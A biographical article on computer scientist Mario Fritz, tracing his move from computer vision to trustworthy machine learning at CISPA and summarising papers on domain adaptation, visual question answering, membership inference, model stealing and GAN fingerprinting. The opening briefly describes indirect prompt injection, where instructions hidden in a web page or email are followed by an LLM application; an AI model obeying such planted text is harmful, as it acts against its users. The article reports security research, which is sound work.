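# Mario Fritz: from computer vision to trustworthy machine learning at CISPA

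## Who is Mario Fritz, and what posts has he held?

Mario Fritz is a German computer scientist who studies the security, privacy and safety of artificial intelligence. He works at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a research institute in Saarbrücken, and is an honorary professor at Saarland University. He began in computer vision, the study of how computers extract information from images and video, such as which objects are present. Most of his recent work is in trustworthy machine learning, which aims to make machine learning systems secure, private, robust, interpretable and safe as well as accurate.

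Much of Fritz's reputation in AI security comes from research on attacks. He and his co-authors have shown how an outsider can copy a model's abilities using its answers to queries (model stealing) and work out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data (membership inference). In 2023 he co-authored one of the first papers on indirect prompt injection. This attack targets applications built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. An attacker puts instructions in text that the application reads as data, such as a web page, and the application follows them. This is now a risk for anyone who lets an AI system read email or browse the web. Fritz has also coordinated ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a research network that the European Union funded from 2022 to 2026.

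Computer vision is hard because a photograph reaches a computer as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Nothing in the grid marks where a pedestrian ends and the pavement begins, and most of the numbers change when the light or the camera moves. Researchers therefore usually collect many example images, often with labels, and adjust a model until its outputs match the examples, rather than writing rules for recognising a pedestrian. In his doctoral thesis, *Modeling, Representing and Learning of Visual Categories* (2008), Fritz listed image search, driver assistance and robotics as uses for the resulting models.

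A model that does well on its test images can still be risky to rely on. Someone may change its answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. A model trained on hospital records may reveal who was a patient. Users may be unable to see why a model reached a decision, or to overrule it. CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, lists ELSA's work on such problems under "technical robustness and safety", "privacy preserving techniques and infrastructures" and "human agency and oversight", which is a fair summary of trustworthy machine learning as a whole. These goals can conflict. For instance, adding noise to protect the people in a dataset usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

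### Degrees and posts

Fritz studied computer science at FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg, according to CISPA. He earned a Diplom, a German degree roughly equal to a master's. He then moved to TU Darmstadt for a doctorate in engineering (Dr.-Ing.), the usual title for computer scientists at German technical universities.

He submitted the thesis on 12 June 2008 and defended it on 8 August. It was about how computers can learn to recognise categories of object, and an EU project called CoSy funded the work. Bernt Schiele, his adviser, examined it together with Pietro Perona, a vision researcher at the California Institute of Technology. *Prof. Dr. Mario Fritz*, the web page of his research group, dates the thesis to 2009, but its title page has 2008, as does *Mario Fritz*, an entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's database of doctorates and their advisers.

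From 2008 to 2010 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), an independent non-profit with close ties to the university. *Mario Fritz*, a short biography from about that time on the lecture site VideoLectures, describes him as working on robot vision systems that combine several kinds of input. One of his recorded talks, from January 2010, is about recognising transparent objects.

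CISPA's biography does not name Fritz's host in Berkeley. Trevor Darrell, a professor of computer vision there, is the obvious candidate. The two kept publishing together after Fritz left, and a publication list at CISPA includes their 2015 paper with Hyun Oh Song and Daniel Goehring on teaching a robot to see where it can grasp an object. Joint papers show that they collaborated, but not that Darrell was his formal host.

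In 2011 Fritz returned to Germany as a senior researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, part of the Max Planck Society, which runs institutes for basic research outside the universities. There he rejoined his adviser, Schiele, who had become a director of the institute and a professor at Saarland University in 2010, according to VideoLectures' *Bernt Schiele*. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* lists Fritz under "Computer Vision and Multimodal Computing" and "Computer Vision and Machine Learning".

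He led a research group there until 2018 and began supervising doctoral students. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Wei-Chen Chiu (2016), Mateusz Malinowski (2017) and Seong Joon Oh (2018). All three received their doctorates from Saarland University because Max Planck institutes do not award them. Malinowski's thesis won the dissertation award of DAGM, the German society for pattern recognition, and the Dr. Eduard Martin award. The database's list of Fritz's students stops at 2018 and depends on people submitting entries, so it does not show how many he has supervised since.

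He joined CISPA in 2018. CISPA, the Max Planck institute and Saarland University are neighbours in Saarbrücken, but CISPA belongs to the Helmholtz Association, which runs Germany's big state-funded research centres. Its field is information security, where computer vision is at most one application among many. CISPA calls him "faculty", its term for the senior scientists who lead research groups. An older German profile at CISPA, from May 2024, gives his title as "leitender Wissenschaftler", or leading scientist.

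Fritz is an honorary professor at Saarland University ("Honorarprofessor" in the German version of his CISPA biography), though CISPA's list of his positions has only "Professor, Saarland University" from 2019. An honorary professorship is a legal status that German universities confer on people of professorial standing whose main job is elsewhere. It does not come with a chair, a salaried position or a department. Unlike an honorary degree, it obliges the holder to teach, normally for a small number of hours and often without pay, and the holder may use the title "Professor". The university probably conferred the title in 2019, since CISPA lists no other appointment for him at Saarland.

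### Present roles

Fritz's two main affiliations are Saarland University and CISPA, both listed in ELLIS's *Mario Fritz*, a directory entry that was online on 5 December 2026. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of machine-learning researchers that began in 2018. It has no central laboratory and works through local units, and Fritz was a founding member of the one in Saarbrücken. The evidence for his other roles varies in age.

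| Role | What it is | Latest source |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty, CISPA | Leads a group on machine learning, security and privacy | CISPA, November 2026 |
| Honorary professor, Saarland University | Teaching post held alongside the main job | CISPA, November 2026 |
| Fellow, ELLIS | Senior membership of the network | CISPA, November 2026 |
| Associate editor, *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* | Oversees peer review at a leading computer-vision journal | Fritz, May 2026 |
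| Scientific advisory board, Bosch AIShield | Advises a Bosch business that sells protection for AI models | Fritz, May 2026 |
| Steering board, Helmholtz.AI | Helps direct the Helmholtz Association's programme for applied AI | Fritz, May 2026 |
| Technical Policy Committee Europe, ACM | Policy work for the main international society of computer scientists | Fritz, May 2026 |

The last four rows may be out of date. The entries are undated and come from a news list that still counts a 2019 workshop and 2021 programme committees as recent. The journal editorship is the most doubtful. CISPA mentioned it in its May 2024 profile of him but not in its November 2026 profile, so his term may have ended.

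Medicine dominates the long list of projects on the same page, because hospitals and genetics laboratories hold data that would be very useful for training models but that they cannot simply hand over. Fritz's projects try two ways around this. One is to train a model on the statistical patterns in real records so that it can produce artificial records, which researchers can share. Fritz coordinated PriSyn, a project funded by the German research ministry, to do this for health records "with strong privacy guarantees", and PRO-GENE-GEN to do it for genetic data. The guarantees matter because a model that produces artificial records can memorise real ones. The standard way to prevent this is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation releases.

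The other way is to leave the records where they are. In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own patients' data and sends only the resulting changes to a central computer, which combines them. Fritz coordinated Trustworthy Federated Data Analytics, a Helmholtz project on this approach, and is a principal investigator in PrivateAIM, which works on securely analyzing medical data held at several sites. He also lists himself as a leading scientist of the Helmholtz Medical Security, Privacy, and AI Research Center and a partner in the German Human Genome-Phenome Archive. His less closely related projects include ImageTox, which looked for early signs of poisoning in images of zebrafish larvae, and AIgency, which deals with what generative AI means for cybersecurity. The page gives no dates for these projects, and some have probably ended.

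He publishes a lot. dblp, the standard bibliography of computer science, lists a paper from early 2025 as his 154th at a conference or workshop. Nearly all of his papers are joint work, as is normal in the field, and the students and postdocs listed as first authors have usually done most of the experiments.

### ELSA

ELSA is the largest project Fritz has run. It started on 1 September 2022 with 26 founding members, including Oxford, ETH Zurich, the University of Helsinki, the Alan Turing Institute in London and companies such as NVIDIA and the Italian defence group Leonardo. ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022) put the EU's share at around 7.5 million euros, with another 2.5 million from the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* gives the exact EU figure as 7,434,058.75 euros. Seven of the founders were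 in the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which did not then belong to the EU's research programme, so they needed national funding.

Ten million euros is not very much for 26 institutions over several years, and ELSA did not use it to build a laboratory. The members kept their own staff and agendas but worked on common problems through the network. CORDIS lists three "grand challenges". The first is robustness guarantees and certification, which means proving, for a given input, that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The second is collaborative learning that stays private and works even when some participants are faulty or hostile. The third is human oversight of automated decisions, which is as much a legal question as a technical one. The members were to try their methods in six areas: health, autonomous driving, robotics, cybersecurity, multimedia and automatic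 document processing. A year in, they set out their plans in *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), a research agenda of about fifty pages.

When the funding arrived, Fritz explained its purpose. He said AI could do much good in healthcare and transport, but "a blessing can quickly turn into a curse" if the technology lacks a secure foundation.

The network had four kinds of activity, according to the CISPA press release *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* (Engel, 2025). Work packages and use cases organised the research and tied it to industry. A benchmark platform let teams compare methods on the same tests. Through two calls for companies, the network had by then given twelve start-ups and small firms 60,000 euros each, plus advice from the researchers. A mobility fund paid for scientists to visit one another.

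By June 2025 more than 220 papers had acknowledged ELSA. In *ELSA*, a set of slides from April 2026, Plamen Angelov of Lancaster University, who led one of the work packages, claims that 80 per cent of the network's publications appeared at top venues and counts more than 60 pieces of software. These are the network's own numbers, and they are hard to interpret because most members had other funding and would have written many of the papers anyway. The policy work is easier to credit to the network. Its members advised the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, and contributed an expert study on Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content.

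The original grant was for three years. In June 2025 the Commission extended it by a year, to 31 August 2026, and the network began to admit new members. *15 research institutions and universities join ELSA* (Engel 2025) lists fifteen, including the Czech Technical University in Prague, Graz University of Technology, the University of Freiburg and the Ukrainian Catholic University in Lviv. Four of the fifteen are in Lisbon. The founding members came from eight countries, all in western or northern Europe, and the new members added Austria, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Ukraine.

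Fritz probably no longer coordinates ELSA, because the project appears to have ended. CISPA wrote in November 2026 that he is "currently coordinating and leading" it, but the grant had run out nearly three months earlier. Angelov's slides give August 2026 as the end date, and the notice for ELLIS's *Final ELSA General Assembly*, held at CISPA from 5 to 7 May 2026, also calls the meeting the "last". Neither the Commission nor CISPA appears to have announced a second extension. A coordinator still has reports to file after an EU grant expires, so CISPA's statement may have been accurate for a while, but the web page is more likely out of date.

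Angelov lists several projects that grew out of ELSA, though no single one has replaced it. In April 2026, ELLIOT, an EU project on large general-purpose models that handle several kinds of data, was already part of the EU's research programme. ELLE, a proposal to the EU's Marie Curie scheme for training researchers, was in negotiation. Another EU application was under review, and a bid to the German research ministry was in preparation. Angelov does not say what role Fritz has in any of them.

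## What did he contribute to computer vision, and with whom?

Fritz worked mainly on computer vision from about 2004 until the mid-2010s. His most frequent co-author is Bernt Schiele, his doctoral adviser. ML Anthology's *Fritz, Mario* lists 116 of his papers up to 2025. About 40 are with Schiele, from object detection in 2005 to later work on image privacy and interpretability, and eight are with Trevor Darrell of Berkeley, all from 2009 to 2014.

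### Recognising categories

By the early 2000s, software could find a particular object, such as one book cover, by matching distinctive details between a new photograph and a stored one. Recognising a category such as cows is harder, because cows differ in colour, build and pose, and a program has to accept a cow it has no picture of while rejecting a horse that looks very similar. In his 2008 thesis, Fritz wrote that people can recognise far more than 10,000 categories. Machines could recognise close to 300, with moderate accuracy and under constrained conditions.

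Researchers had two main ways of modelling a category. A generative model describes what the category's members look like. It works well on unfamiliar or partly hidden examples but produces many false positives. A discriminative model learns only what separates the category from others, so it is better at telling cows from horses. But the discriminative method Fritz used first had to be given the location and size of the image region to examine.

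In *Integrating Representative and Discriminant Models for Object Category Detection* (2005), Fritz, Leibe, Schiele and Barbara Caputo (then at KTH Stockholm) ran a representative model and a discriminant model one after the other. Their program cuts small patches out of the training images and groups similar ones into a "codebook", recording where on the object each kind of patch occurs. A wheel, for instance, sits low and to one side of a car's centre. In a new image, each patch that matches the codebook adds votes for the position of the object's centre and the object's size. Places where many votes coincide become candidate detections.

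Since the votes are independent, a wheel like one training car's and a windscreen like another's can together support the detection of a car that resembles neither. This stage doesn't check that the parts form a sensible whole, so the discriminative stage does. It uses a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between labelled examples, to compare the layout of patches in each candidate with layouts from the training images and reject poor matches.

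The second stage improved detection only a little. At the setting where the share of objects found equals the share of detections that are correct, the score rose from 87.6 to 88.6 per cent for cars, from 92.5 to 93.2 for cows and from 80 to 84 for motorbikes, and did not change for horses. The second stage reduced confusion between categories much more. On pictures of cows, the generative horse detector alone produced 0.53 false alarms per image, while the full system produced 0.08. Part of that drop came from running all four detectors together and using the second stage's scores to settle conflicts.

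Most of the components came from Fritz's co-authors. Leibe and Schiele had developed the generative method with Aleš Leonardis, and Caputo had helped to develop the discriminative one. Combining the two methods was new, and it required both stages to work from the same codebook. As first author, Fritz probably did most of the work of combining them.

The thesis also combined other opposing approaches. One part used both labelled and unlabelled training images, because labelling by hand was the main obstacle to covering more categories. Another presented a method that learned visual building blocks from the images themselves, and these ranged from small local details to whole outlines. A later book chapter, *Towards Integration of Different Paradigms in Modeling, Representation, and Learning* (2010), used such building blocks to discover categories without labels.

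Deep neural networks, which learn their own features from very large image collections, replaced the codebooks after about 2012. The two-step design lasted longer. Several early deep-learning detectors also proposed candidate regions and then classified them.

### From shop photographs to webcams

A recogniser trained on pictures from one camera may fail on pictures from another. Fritz had worked on this kind of problem since at least 2004, when he co-wrote a paper on how real-world conditions affect the classification of materials. *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (2010), his best-known vision paper, addressed the problem during his time in Berkeley. Saenko and Kulis were the first two authors, Fritz the third and Darrell the last. The paper was one of the first on domain adaptation for object recognition, which means making a model trained on one kind of image work on images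 that look different.

For the experiments they assembled 4,652 images, most of them of 31 kinds of office object, from three sources. Product photographs from Amazon show each object in studio lighting, usually from a standard angle. Photographs taken with a digital SLR camera in a real office are sharp and have little noise. Webcam pictures show the same objects as the SLR photographs, but at low resolution, with noise and distorted colours. The download link pointed to Fritz's own web space at Berkeley, so he probably played a substantial part in building the collection.

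The recogniser represents each image by its counts of 800 typical local patterns, and gives a new image the label of the training image with the most similar counts. A change of camera, lighting or background alters the counts for any object, so the shop photograph most similar to a webcam picture of a mug may well show a stapler.

Saenko and colleagues therefore replaced the ordinary distance between two images with a learned one:

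d(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ W (x − y)

Here x and y are the lists of counts for two images, and W is a square matrix of weights. If W is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary squared distance. The program learns W from pairs of images, one from each domain. A shop photograph and a webcam picture of the same category must be closer than a limit u, and those of different categories must be at least a distance ℓ apart. Among the matrices that roughly satisfy these constraints, the program picks the one that minimises tr(W) − log det W. That expression is smallest for the identity matrix, so minimising it keeps W as close to the identity as the constraints allow.

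There is an equivalent way to see this. W can be written as GᵀG, and the learned distance is then the ordinary distance after applying the transformation G to both images. G moves shop photographs and webcam pictures into a common space in which differences caused by the camera count for less. (The experiments used a non-linear version of the same method.)

The table gives the percentage of test images the recogniser labelled correctly when it had three labelled examples per category from the new domain. The "later variant" is a follow-up method by the same four researchers that no longer requires W to be symmetric.

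| Training images → test images | No adaptation | New-domain labels alone | 2010 method | Later variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon → webcam | 3 | 43 | 44 | 48 |
| SLR → webcam | 25 | 23 | 31 | 30 |
| Webcam → SLR | 14 | 20 | 27 | 25 |

Without adaptation, training on the Amazon photographs gave a score of 3 per cent, the same as random guessing among 31 categories. Adaptation raised this to 44, but the three webcam examples per category gave 43 on their own. In this hardest case, the method therefore gained almost nothing from the shop photographs, and the later variant gained about five points. The gains were clearer between the two cameras. Scores are best compared within a row, since the same webcam-only baseline scored 43 in one comparison and 23 in another.

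A different experiment supports the idea better. Saenko and colleagues learned the transformation on half of the categories, using pictures of the same objects from both cameras. They then tested it on the other half, for which they had no labels from the new camera. Accuracy on the webcam-to-SLR task rose from 37 to 49 per cent, and to 53 per cent with the later variant. The program had evidently learned something about the change of camera that did not depend on the objects. This is useful because nobody wants to relabel every category for each new camera.

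The image collection has stayed in use longer than the method. UMass Lowell's *Domain Adaptation for Object recognition* offers it for download, and under the name Office-31 it became a standard test for domain adaptation. In *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (2015), Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, including Darrell and Kate Saenko, cited reports that training a deep network on a large dataset reduces dataset bias but does not remove it. Models trained on huge collections of web images now do well on Office-31, though a change of scanner or hospital can still make a medical model less accurate.

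### Folding laundry

Fritz also worked with Darrell and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel on robots that handle clothes. Cloth is hard for a robot to handle because it can take so many shapes. *Parametrized Shape Models for Clothing* (2011), by Miller, Fritz and colleagues, describes each type of garment by an adjustable outline, with 8 parameters for a towel and 24 for a T-shirt. The program locates the sleeves and collar by adjusting the outline until it fits the garment in the camera image. A PR2, a two-armed research robot, then makes a fold, and the program fits the outline again before the next fold.

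*A Geometric Approach to Robotic Laundry Folding* (2012), by Miller, van den Berg and colleagues, including Ken Goldberg, another Berkeley roboticist, added a simplified physical model of cloth. CISPA lists a third paper with Abbeel, about socks. Recent laundry-folding robots mostly learn from human demonstrations and don't use hand-built outlines.

### Questions about images

At the Max Planck Institute, Fritz and his doctoral student Mateusz Malinowski worked on programs that could answer ordinary questions about a photograph, such as how many chairs there are or what is on the bed. This is harder than naming objects. They called the task a visual Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by their answers in conversation.

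Malinowski and Fritz (2014) created the DAQUAR dataset for *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes* because no substantial question-answering dataset existed for real scenes. Five people wrote 12,468 question-answer pairs about 1,449 indoor photographs. An answer could be a number, a basic colour, an object from 894 categories or a list of these.

Their program first divides the photograph into regions and estimates how likely each region is to be a chair, a table or one of 35 other things. It then draws up a list of facts about the objects, their colours and their positions. Separately, it translates the question into a logical formula and evaluates the formula against the facts. Its weakness is that the facts are often wrong, and a single mislabelled region is enough to make a count wrong.

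The remedy was not to commit to one list. A "world" in the paper's title is one complete way of labelling the regions, and the program adds up the support for an answer over many of them:

P(A | Q, S) = Σ_W Σ_T P(A | W, T) P(W | S) P(T | Q)

A is the answer, Q the question and S the division of the image into regions. W is a world and T a possible reading of the question as a formula. P(A | W, T) is 1 if T gives the answer A in W, and 0 if not. Each combination of W and T is weighted by the probability of W given the image and the probability of T given the question. Ten regions with 37 possible labels each allow nearly five quadrillion worlds, so the program draws 25 at random according to their probabilities.

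On a subset restricted to the 37 kinds of object, accuracy rose from 9.69 per cent with only the most likely world to 12.73 per cent with many worlds. People scored 60.27 per cent. The subset had only 286 questions, so the improvement was about nine more correct answers.

Malinowski and Fritz also tested the program on simple questions generated from templates. With hand-labelled regions, it answered about 60 per cent of them correctly, and with automatic labels about 11 per cent. They concluded that vision was a serious bottleneck. But even with hand-labelled regions, the program correctly answered just 12.47 per cent of the questions that people had written, so understanding free-form language was evidently at least as hard for it as vision.

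A year later, *Ask Your Neurons* (Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz, 2015) replaced the facts and formulas with a neural network trained to produce an answer directly from the image's pixels and the question's words. A convolutional network, already trained to classify photographs, turns the image into a list of numbers. A second network, an LSTM, takes in those numbers together with the question, one word at a time, and keeps a running memory. After the question mark, it produces answer words until it outputs a stop symbol. Training adjusts both networks together, and nobody has to specify what counts as a fact.

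The best version scored 19.43 per cent on the full dataset. The 2014 program had scored 7.86 per cent, even with hand-labelled regions. People scored only 50.20 per cent because many of the questions have several reasonable answers. They scored 60.50 per cent when an answer only had to match one of several other people's.

Malinowski and colleagues then trained a version of the network without any images, and it still scored 17.15 per cent, little more than two points below the full network. In one example, the question was "How many burner knobs are there?" The full network correctly answered 4, while the version without images answered 6 because its training data contained the same question about another photograph, where the answer was 6.

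They described such patterns as a form of common sense, and some are, such as the fact that a kettle usually stands on a stove. But people who guessed without the images were right only 7 to 8 per cent of the time. If common sense explained the network's score, they should have done about as well. The network had probably learned the habits of the five people who wrote the questions, which would make DAQUAR a weaker test of vision than it appeared. The paper deserves credit for reporting the image-free result prominently. Fritz returned to the problem in 2020 in a paper with Vedika Agarwal and Rakshith Shetty on spurious correlations in visual question answering.

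Much larger datasets soon replaced DAQUAR, and AI assistants now routinely answer questions about photographs. A longer version of the paper, also called *Ask Your Neurons* (2016), describes the system's general design as an encoder-decoder, in which one part encodes the input and another generates text from it. Many current models that accept images still connect an image encoder to a text generator in this way.

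### Where people look

Fritz worked with Andreas Bulling, who led another group at the institute, on estimating where a person is looking from ordinary camera images. Existing datasets came from laboratories, with controlled light and cooperative subjects. For *Appearance-Based Gaze Estimation in the Wild* (2015), Zhang, Sugano and colleagues collected 213,659 images from 15 people during more than three months of normal laptop use. Their neural network clearly beat earlier methods when trained on one dataset and tested on another, the same kind of test as moving from shop photographs to a webcam. The extended study, *MPIIGaze* (2017), found that image resolution and using both eyes affected accuracy, while head position was less informative. Fifteen people is a small sample, but the data are still in use. *EyeTheia* (2026), an eye-tracking toolbox for consumer laptops, uses the full-face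 version as its main dataset because it matches how people sit in front of a webcam.

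## How did his work move from recognising images to privacy and security?

Fritz's work began to move towards privacy and security at least two years before he joined CISPA in 2018. In 2015 he, Seong Joon Oh, Rodrigo Benenson and Bernt Schiele published a computer vision method for recognising people in private photo albums, which uses the body and the surroundings as well as the face. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2017) describes the method at greater length. In 2016 the same four researchers used it to test how well people can avoid being recognised.

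### Recognition without faces

People who want to stay anonymous in a photograph often blur or black out their heads. *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this works on about 40,000 Flickr photographs of some 2,000 people. The program starts from photographs in which somebody has already tagged a person by name, and tries to name the people in the rest.

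The system first tries to identify each person separately from the head, the body and the scene. It then compares pairs of people within an album and is more likely to give two of them the same name if they look like the same person. It can therefore name a woman whose head is blacked out if another picture shows her face and the same coat. In one test, with a single head blacked out and tags from a different day, this second step raised accuracy from 15 to 39 per cent.

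The table gives the percentage of people the program named correctly. The last row is what it would score by always guessing the person who appears most often.

| Material available to the program | Tags from the same event | Tags from a different day |
|---|---|---|
| About ten tags per person, heads visible | 86.4 | 51.1 |
| About ten tags per person, all heads blacked out | 71.3 | 23.9 |
| 1.25 tags per person on average, heads visible | 56.8 | 31.9 |
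| Guessing | 0.8 | 2 |

People wear the same clothes throughout an event, so hiding their heads in photographs does little to prevent recognition. Oh and colleagues concluded that users protect themselves better by ensuring there are no tagged photographs from the same event than by blacking out every head. Blurring protects less than blacking out because a program trained on blurred pictures can still extract some information from a blurred face.

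These figures could overstate or understate the risk to privacy. The program only had to choose among a few hundred people it already had tagged pictures of, which is much easier than picking a stranger out of a whole city. But it also ignored the time, place and comments attached to each photograph, so Oh and colleagues called their results a lower bound on the loss of privacy.

### A privacy adviser for photographs

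A year later, while Fritz was still at the Max Planck Institute, *Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2017) proposed software that warns people before they post a picture that reveals more than they would like. The researchers used European and American privacy law and the rules of social networks to draw up a list of 68 attributes, such as a face, a licence plate or a medical treatment. Annotators labelled 22,167 photographs with these attributes.

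In a survey, 305 online workers rated how badly they would feel their privacy violated if they accidentally shared each kind of information, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The answers varied so much that a single division into private and public pictures would have suited few of them. The software therefore computes a personal score:

risk = maxₐ (yₐ × uₐ)

Here yₐ is the estimated probability that the picture shows attribute a, and uₐ is the user's rating for that attribute. If the software estimates a 90 per cent probability that the picture shows a passport, and the user rates passports at 5, the passport scores 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The picture's score is the highest score of any attribute, so one passport is enough to trigger a warning even if the rest of the picture is harmless.

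A second, smaller survey compared people's ratings of actual pictures with their stated preferences. The two matched for passports and credit cards, but people underestimated how private family photographs and cars with visible licence plates were by their own standards. The paper's main claim, that the software follows users' preferences better than the users do, depends on the measure. The version using the formula was better than the users at picking out the sensitive images, but its scores were further off on average (1.27 points, against 1.1 for the users). A second version, which predicts the score directly, was off by 1.03. A rating that differs from a stated preference is also not necessarily a mistake, because someone who says that family occasions are private and then happily shares a picture of one may have a more relaxed view of that picture.

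Fritz continued the work on photographs after changing institutes. He lists a 2020 paper on automatically detecting bystanders, which was runner-up for a privacy prize from Inria, France's computer science institute, and CNIL, the country's data protection authority. He also co-organised workshops in 2019 and 2020 on the "bright and dark sides" of computer vision.

### Who was in the training data?

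In the papers on photographs, the picture itself reveals private information about people. A trained model can also reveal such information, even if its owner never releases the training data, through membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was used in training. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who finds out that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

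The attack is possible because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, were the first to use this against machine learning models. They trained several "shadow" models to imitate the target. Because they had chosen the shadow models' training data, they could teach another program to distinguish a model's answers about records in its training set from its answers about other records. This took a lot of preparation, so real attackers might seldom manage it.

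*ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) removed the requirements one by one. Fritz was the fifth of six authors, most of them security researchers at CISPA.

| Attack | Shadow models | Must know the target's design | Needs data similar to the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues | Several | Yes | Yes |
| *ML-Leaks*, first | One | No | Yes |
| *ML-Leaks*, second | One | No | No |
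| *ML-Leaks*, third | None | No | No |

The first attack did as well as the original. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 categories, 95 per cent of the records it flagged were training records (precision), and it found 95 per cent of all training records (recall). More surprisingly, the second attack reached 94 per cent precision and 93 per cent recall against the same picture classifier using a shadow model trained on newsgroup messages. The shadow model evidently does not have to imitate the target, because overconfidence looks much the same in text and image models. The third attack, which just checks whether the target's highest probability exceeds a threshold, was only slightly worse on most datasets.

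In the CIFAR-100 test, though, the target model classified only 22 per cent of new pictures correctly, against essentially all of its training pictures. It had memorised its examples instead of learning the categories (overfitting), and few people would deploy such a model. On census records, where the target did almost equally well on old and new data, the attack was no better than guessing. The test sets were also half training records and half others. If one candidate in a hundred were a training record, only about 16 per cent of the records the same attack flagged would be training records. Still, the first attack also worked on models that Google's commercial service had trained, with about 90 per cent precision and recall on shopping data.

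Because overfitting causes most of the leak, Salem and colleagues proposed two defences that reduce it. The first is dropout, which switches off random connections during training so that the network cannot rely on memorised details. On CIFAR-100, dropout cut the attack's precision and recall to about 60 per cent, even when the attacker knew about the defence, and lowered the network's accuracy by one percentage point. The second is model stacking, which trains two models on the data and a third on their outputs. It had a similar effect and also works for models that are not neural networks, but the owner must train and run three models instead of one.

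*RelaxLoss* (2022), by Dingfan Chen, Ning Yu and Fritz, addresses the cause more directly. Training normally pushes the model's error on its examples towards zero. *RelaxLoss* sets a target above zero and raises the error again when it falls below the target, so that errors on training examples stay close to those on new ones. The full title describes the protection as "without losing utility", and accuracy does hold up well. However, someone has to choose the target level, and the protection has only been shown against the attacks the researchers tried, so a cleverer attack may get past it. More recently, *DocMIA* (2025), by Khanh Nguyen, Raouf Kerkouche, Fritz and Dimosthenis Karatzas, extended membership inference to models that answer questions about scanned documents.

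### Copying a model through its answers

Fritz had also started studying what models reveal about themselves before he left the Max Planck Institute. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, written with Oh, Max Augustin and Schiele, appeared at a conference in spring 2018, for which submissions had closed the previous autumn. It showed that the answers of a black-box model, which outsiders can query but not look inside, can reveal details such as the network's architecture.

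In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) asked whether an outsider could copy what a model does without knowing how it works, what data it was trained on or even what its output categories mean. In their method, the outsider sends the model a large number of pictures, records the probabilities it returns, and uses them as labels to train a new network to give the same answers.

They tried this on four models, which classified everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of a diabetic eye disease. The query pictures came from big general collections, whose categories included only about 1 per cent of the bird species and none of the disease stages. According to a short version of *Knockoff Nets*, each copy still reached more than 82 per cent of its original's accuracy. One object category was the cartoon character Homer Simpson. The copy recognised 92 per cent of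 his pictures although it had trained on none. The original had assigned other pictures some probability of being Homer, and the copy learned from those.

Orekondy and colleagues also built a "reasonable" copy of a commercial image-analysis service for 30 dollars. In one case, a more elaborate version of the attack, which learns which pictures to send, needed 10,000 queries where random pictures needed 60,000. But random pictures were usually almost as good.

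Both the original models and the copies started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a huge public image collection, so they had much in common from the outset. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli et al., 2019) repeated the attack on other models. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack worked well even when the copy had a different architecture, provided both networks were pre-trained. This limits the attack only mildly, since most people who build an image classifier start from a pre-trained network.

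The obvious defence, returning only the top answer without the probabilities, is not very effective. On the object model, a copy trained on top answers alone still had 76 per cent of the original's accuracy. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz therefore tried a more active defence in *Prediction Poisoning* (2020). It changes the returned probabilities so that a network trained on them learns in the wrong direction, and it limits how far they may move from the true ones. Honest customers get the distorted probabilities too, so the owner has to balance their interests against protection. The distortion matters little to someone who only wants to know what is in a picture, but it could matter to a doctor who needs to know how likely the answer is to be correct. If the defence never changes the top answer, a thief can still ignore the probabilities and use the weaker attack of training on top answers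 alone.

Image generators have since made it easier to find suitable queries. *Stealix* (2025), by Zhixiong Zhuang, Hui-Po Wang, Maria-Irina Nicolae and Fritz, uses one to produce the query images and improves the text prompts step by step. An attacker therefore needs neither a relevant image collection nor skill in writing prompts. CISPA lists another 2025 paper on stealing medical models that handle both images and text.

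### Tracing generated images

The victim of a copied model or a faked photograph may want to prove where it came from. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2019), by Ning Yu, Larry Davis and Fritz, is about doing this for faked images. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. GANs were the main source of realistic fake faces at the time.

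Investigators can sometimes link a photograph to a particular camera because the sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise. Yu, Davis and Fritz showed that GANs leave a similar "fingerprint". They trained a classifier on real pictures and on the output of several GANs, and it learned to identify which GAN had made a new picture. Even two GANs that differed only in the random numbers used to start training left different fingerprints.

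The classifier can only identify generators whose pictures it has trained on, which excludes private or brand-new ones. Noise, blurring, cropping or compression can also disturb the fingerprint. Training on pictures altered in the same ways restores much of the accuracy, but an investigator can't foresee every alteration.

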